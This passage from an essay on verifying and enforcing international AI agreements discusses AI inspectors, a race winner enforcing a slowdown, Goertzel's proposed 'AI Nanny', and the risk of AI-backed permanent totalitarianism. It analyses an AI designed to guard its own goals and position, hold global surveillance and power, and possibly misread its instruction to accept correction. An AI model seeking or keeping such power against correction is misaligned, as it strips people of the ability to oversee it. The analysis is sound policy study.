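The other parts of the inspection would also have to work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and warns that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. Suppose that to catch a violation, inspectors must find the chips (with a 95% chance of success), measure how much computing the chips have done (90%) and work out what it was for (40%). They would catch about 34% of violations. Finding the chips every time would raise that only to 36%, but working out the purpose 60% of the time would raise it to 51%. AI inspectors would therefore be most valuable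 for judging what a computation was for, which is unfortunately also the task that requires the most trust in them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also explains why inspectors can't just test public AI products. A government could be running thousands of copies of an unreleased model for cyberattacks or dangerous research, and tests of the public products wouldn't reveal it.

A more ambitious approach is to make the AI systems doing the research refuse to cheat. A secret programme that uses AI for most of its research needs few human employees, so it has few potential whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of designing AI systems to follow principles that governments have agreed on, such as refusing to violate treaties. It says this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of serious research,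 but may be extremely difficult for future ones. The owner of a model might also retrain it to remove the refusal, so inspectors would have to control the model as well as its original training.

Even a very good monitor only helps governments discover a violation sooner. They still have to agree on a response, which they failed to do in time with North Korea. Some writers therefore considered giving AI a role in enforcement.

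### Letting the winner make the rules

Shulman and Armstrong thought that early AI systems might make verification and enforcement easier. If these systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules. They would then have a chance to "go slow" on the later, more dangerous steps.

This idea appears in their discussion of arms control, but it would differ from a treaty between equals, in which each country accepts limits in return for limits on the others. A country with a decisive advantage could restrict its rivals without their consent, and nobody could make it obey its own rules. If it decided that its scientists were careful enough to go faster, the other countries could object but not stop it.

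The arrangement might still prevent a disaster. Suppose that building the first very powerful AI in a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Building the next, much stronger generation carries a 30% risk if the race goes on and 5% if its developers take their time. Racing through both steps gives a 56% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the winner of the first step makes everyone slow down for the second, the chance rises to 76%. If a treaty held and reduced the risk to 5% at both steps, the chance would be 90%.

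With these numbers, a treaty is worth trying even if it will probably collapse, provided that whoever wins the resulting race then slows everyone down. But if a collapsed treaty would lead to a race through both steps, the treaty needs about a 58% chance of holding to be better than relying on the winner. In either case, the winner can reduce only the risks that remain after it has won.

The winner would also need an AI strong enough to control nuclear-armed rivals and already safe enough to use that way. Shulman and Armstrong's own warning about AIs that seem benevolent only while they are weak applies here. A leader that put its new AI in charge of enforcement would make it powerful, probably in a hurry, because the leader's advantage might not last.

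Tomasik thought some form of global government would probably be ideal in the long run, because nation states have reduced violence within their own borders. He listed it among ways to improve cooperation, but it matters how such a government forms. If states expect the winner of the race to rule them, they have more reason to race, or to attack the leader before it finishes.

Consent would help most if governments gave it before any country had won the AI race. The United States and China might agree that whichever of them won would follow the same rules as the other, share the benefits, and put the enforcement system under joint control. Each would then lose less by coming second. In Powell's terms, waiting would be worth more, so neither country would have as much reason to fight now.

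But a winner could break such a promise, for the reasons Fearon gave. To make it believable, the two countries would need to build shared control into the system from the start. They might, for example, run the AI only in data centres where both had staff, and require both to authorise its use. MIRI's draft treaty requires two approvals of this kind for training runs. But if enforcement also needed both approvals, a government that broke the agreement could veto any action against itself.

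An outside body might avoid this deadlock. Uppsala University (2026), in its work on past arms control treaties, lists features that affect whether an agreement can deter cheating, including how much access inspectors have, whether the parties or an independent organisation carry out the oversight, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. An independent organisation with an automatic right to act would be harder to block, but it would also hold a great deal of power that the countries that created it might not be able to take back.

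### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, who ran two software companies, proposed giving the job to a machine. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by about as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance all over the world and control a huge number of robots. It would choose its actions by working out which would best achieve a fixed set of goals, which would tell it to:

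- avoid changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
- stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its original goals
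- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He thought people could not, in practice, stop technology from advancing, and that small groups would increasingly be able to do more damage with less money and skill. He expected people to become less able to monitor these dangers themselves. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity, and that permanently restricting new technology would be undesirable. If he was right about all of this, a temporary guardian looks like a reasonable compromise.

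Goertzel did not much like his own idea of an AI nanny. He compared it to government, which he also found offensive but necessary, and said he wanted people to think about the proposal and its alternatives, not to start building it. A year later, in his response to Chalmers, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also allowed for a nanny that would hold back the singularity for ever, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier objection to permanent restrictions.

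The most important claim is that a nanny would be easier to build. Goertzel argued that keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically redesigns itself poses very thorny problems, and the nanny would be programmed not to do this. But according to *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel's own list supports them, because the nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of its plans before it acted, and a small error in how it defined opposition or a threat could affect all of those people.

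His answer to this was only partly reassuring. The nanny would be instructed to be open to correction, but he admitted that it might misinterpret that instruction. He offered no remedy if someone noticed a fatal flaw soon after it took control, writing only "Oops". He recommended getting to know how the nanny behaved before giving it too much power.

He also rejected the argument that almost any capable AI would seek resources and power. He thought it applied to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas the nanny would have no equals. Shulman and Armstrong relied on a broader version of the argument, in which resources and protection from attack are useful for many different goals. The nanny's goals would also explicitly include protecting its own position, so it would have a reason to hold on to power even without a rival.

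Such a system would have to run for two hundred years without a serious failure. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of going wrong irreversibly, the chance over the whole period would be about 18%. To keep the total below 5%, the annual chance would have to be below about one in 3,900. The handover would also be difficult. People would have to develop a more intelligent AI under the supervision of a machine whose job was to prevent dangerous technology, and the nanny would have to recognise when the AI they were building was no longer a threat but its own replacement.

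Goertzel accepted that to install the AI nanny, either one group would have to take power without asking everyone else, or the leading governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did. In the first case, the winning group would be the enforcer, acting through the AI. He hoped the second would become easier once leaders understood the risks. He preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly because people might suspect a small group of programming the nanny to obey its members. They might even capture the developers and torture them for the password.

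An international project to build a nanny would also have to finish before anyone else built AGI. Goertzel thought a nanny might take a couple of decades if people really tried, but a reader objected that others would be building their own AGI in the meantime, and that the nanny might not be the strongest. Goertzel described the nanny as more intelligent than people, so a team able to build one would already be among the leaders in AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a related worry from Goertzel and a co-author that governments might not act until some achievement, an "AGI Sputnik", made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, and that full human-level AGI might then arrive before they had finished negotiating.

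The same survey mentions a less centralised idea, in which a network of AGIs would monitor the world and stop any one of them from suddenly gaining too much power. This would avoid depending on a single machine, but it would be much less useful if all the machines had similar designs and shared a fault, or if they found it easier to cooperate than to police each other.

### A government that nobody could remove

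Shulman and Armstrong listed permanent totalitarianism among the possible results of a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion, citing Caplan's 2008 chapter on the totalitarian threat. They did not explain how AI would make such a regime permanent, but it might remove two threats that have ended past dictatorships. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it, and the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 after his army changed sides. A government with a decisive advantage would have no foreign army to fear, and if machines did its policing, it would not need to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

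The tools for verifying an AI agreement would also make political repression easier. A lie detector that can show whether an official knows about a secret laboratory could also show whether a citizen supports the opposition. An AI that searches every message for signs of banned research could search the same messages for signs of a planned protest. Even if the AI followed its instructions perfectly, the people who gave them could abuse their power.

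Some proposals carry much less of this risk than others. A secret police force would have little use for an inspector that was confined to declared data centres and could report only whether a training run broke the rules, but it would find a system with access to everyone's communications very useful, whatever the treaty said about the system's purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention "sousveillance", in which private citizens record and monitor the authorities, as one way to protect civil liberties. It might expose abuses, but it would not by itself enable people to stop a government that controlled the only superintelligent AI.

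Goertzel's nanny has two protections against permanent rule, the 200-year limit and the instruction not to do what most people would oppose. Both depend on the nanny to interpret and obey them, since no human institution could force it to leave. With shared control, several governments would at least have to agree before one of them could misuse the system, but they might do so. Two authoritarian governments could cooperate honestly on AI safety while also helping each other stay in power, and inspectors looking only for treaty violations would find none.
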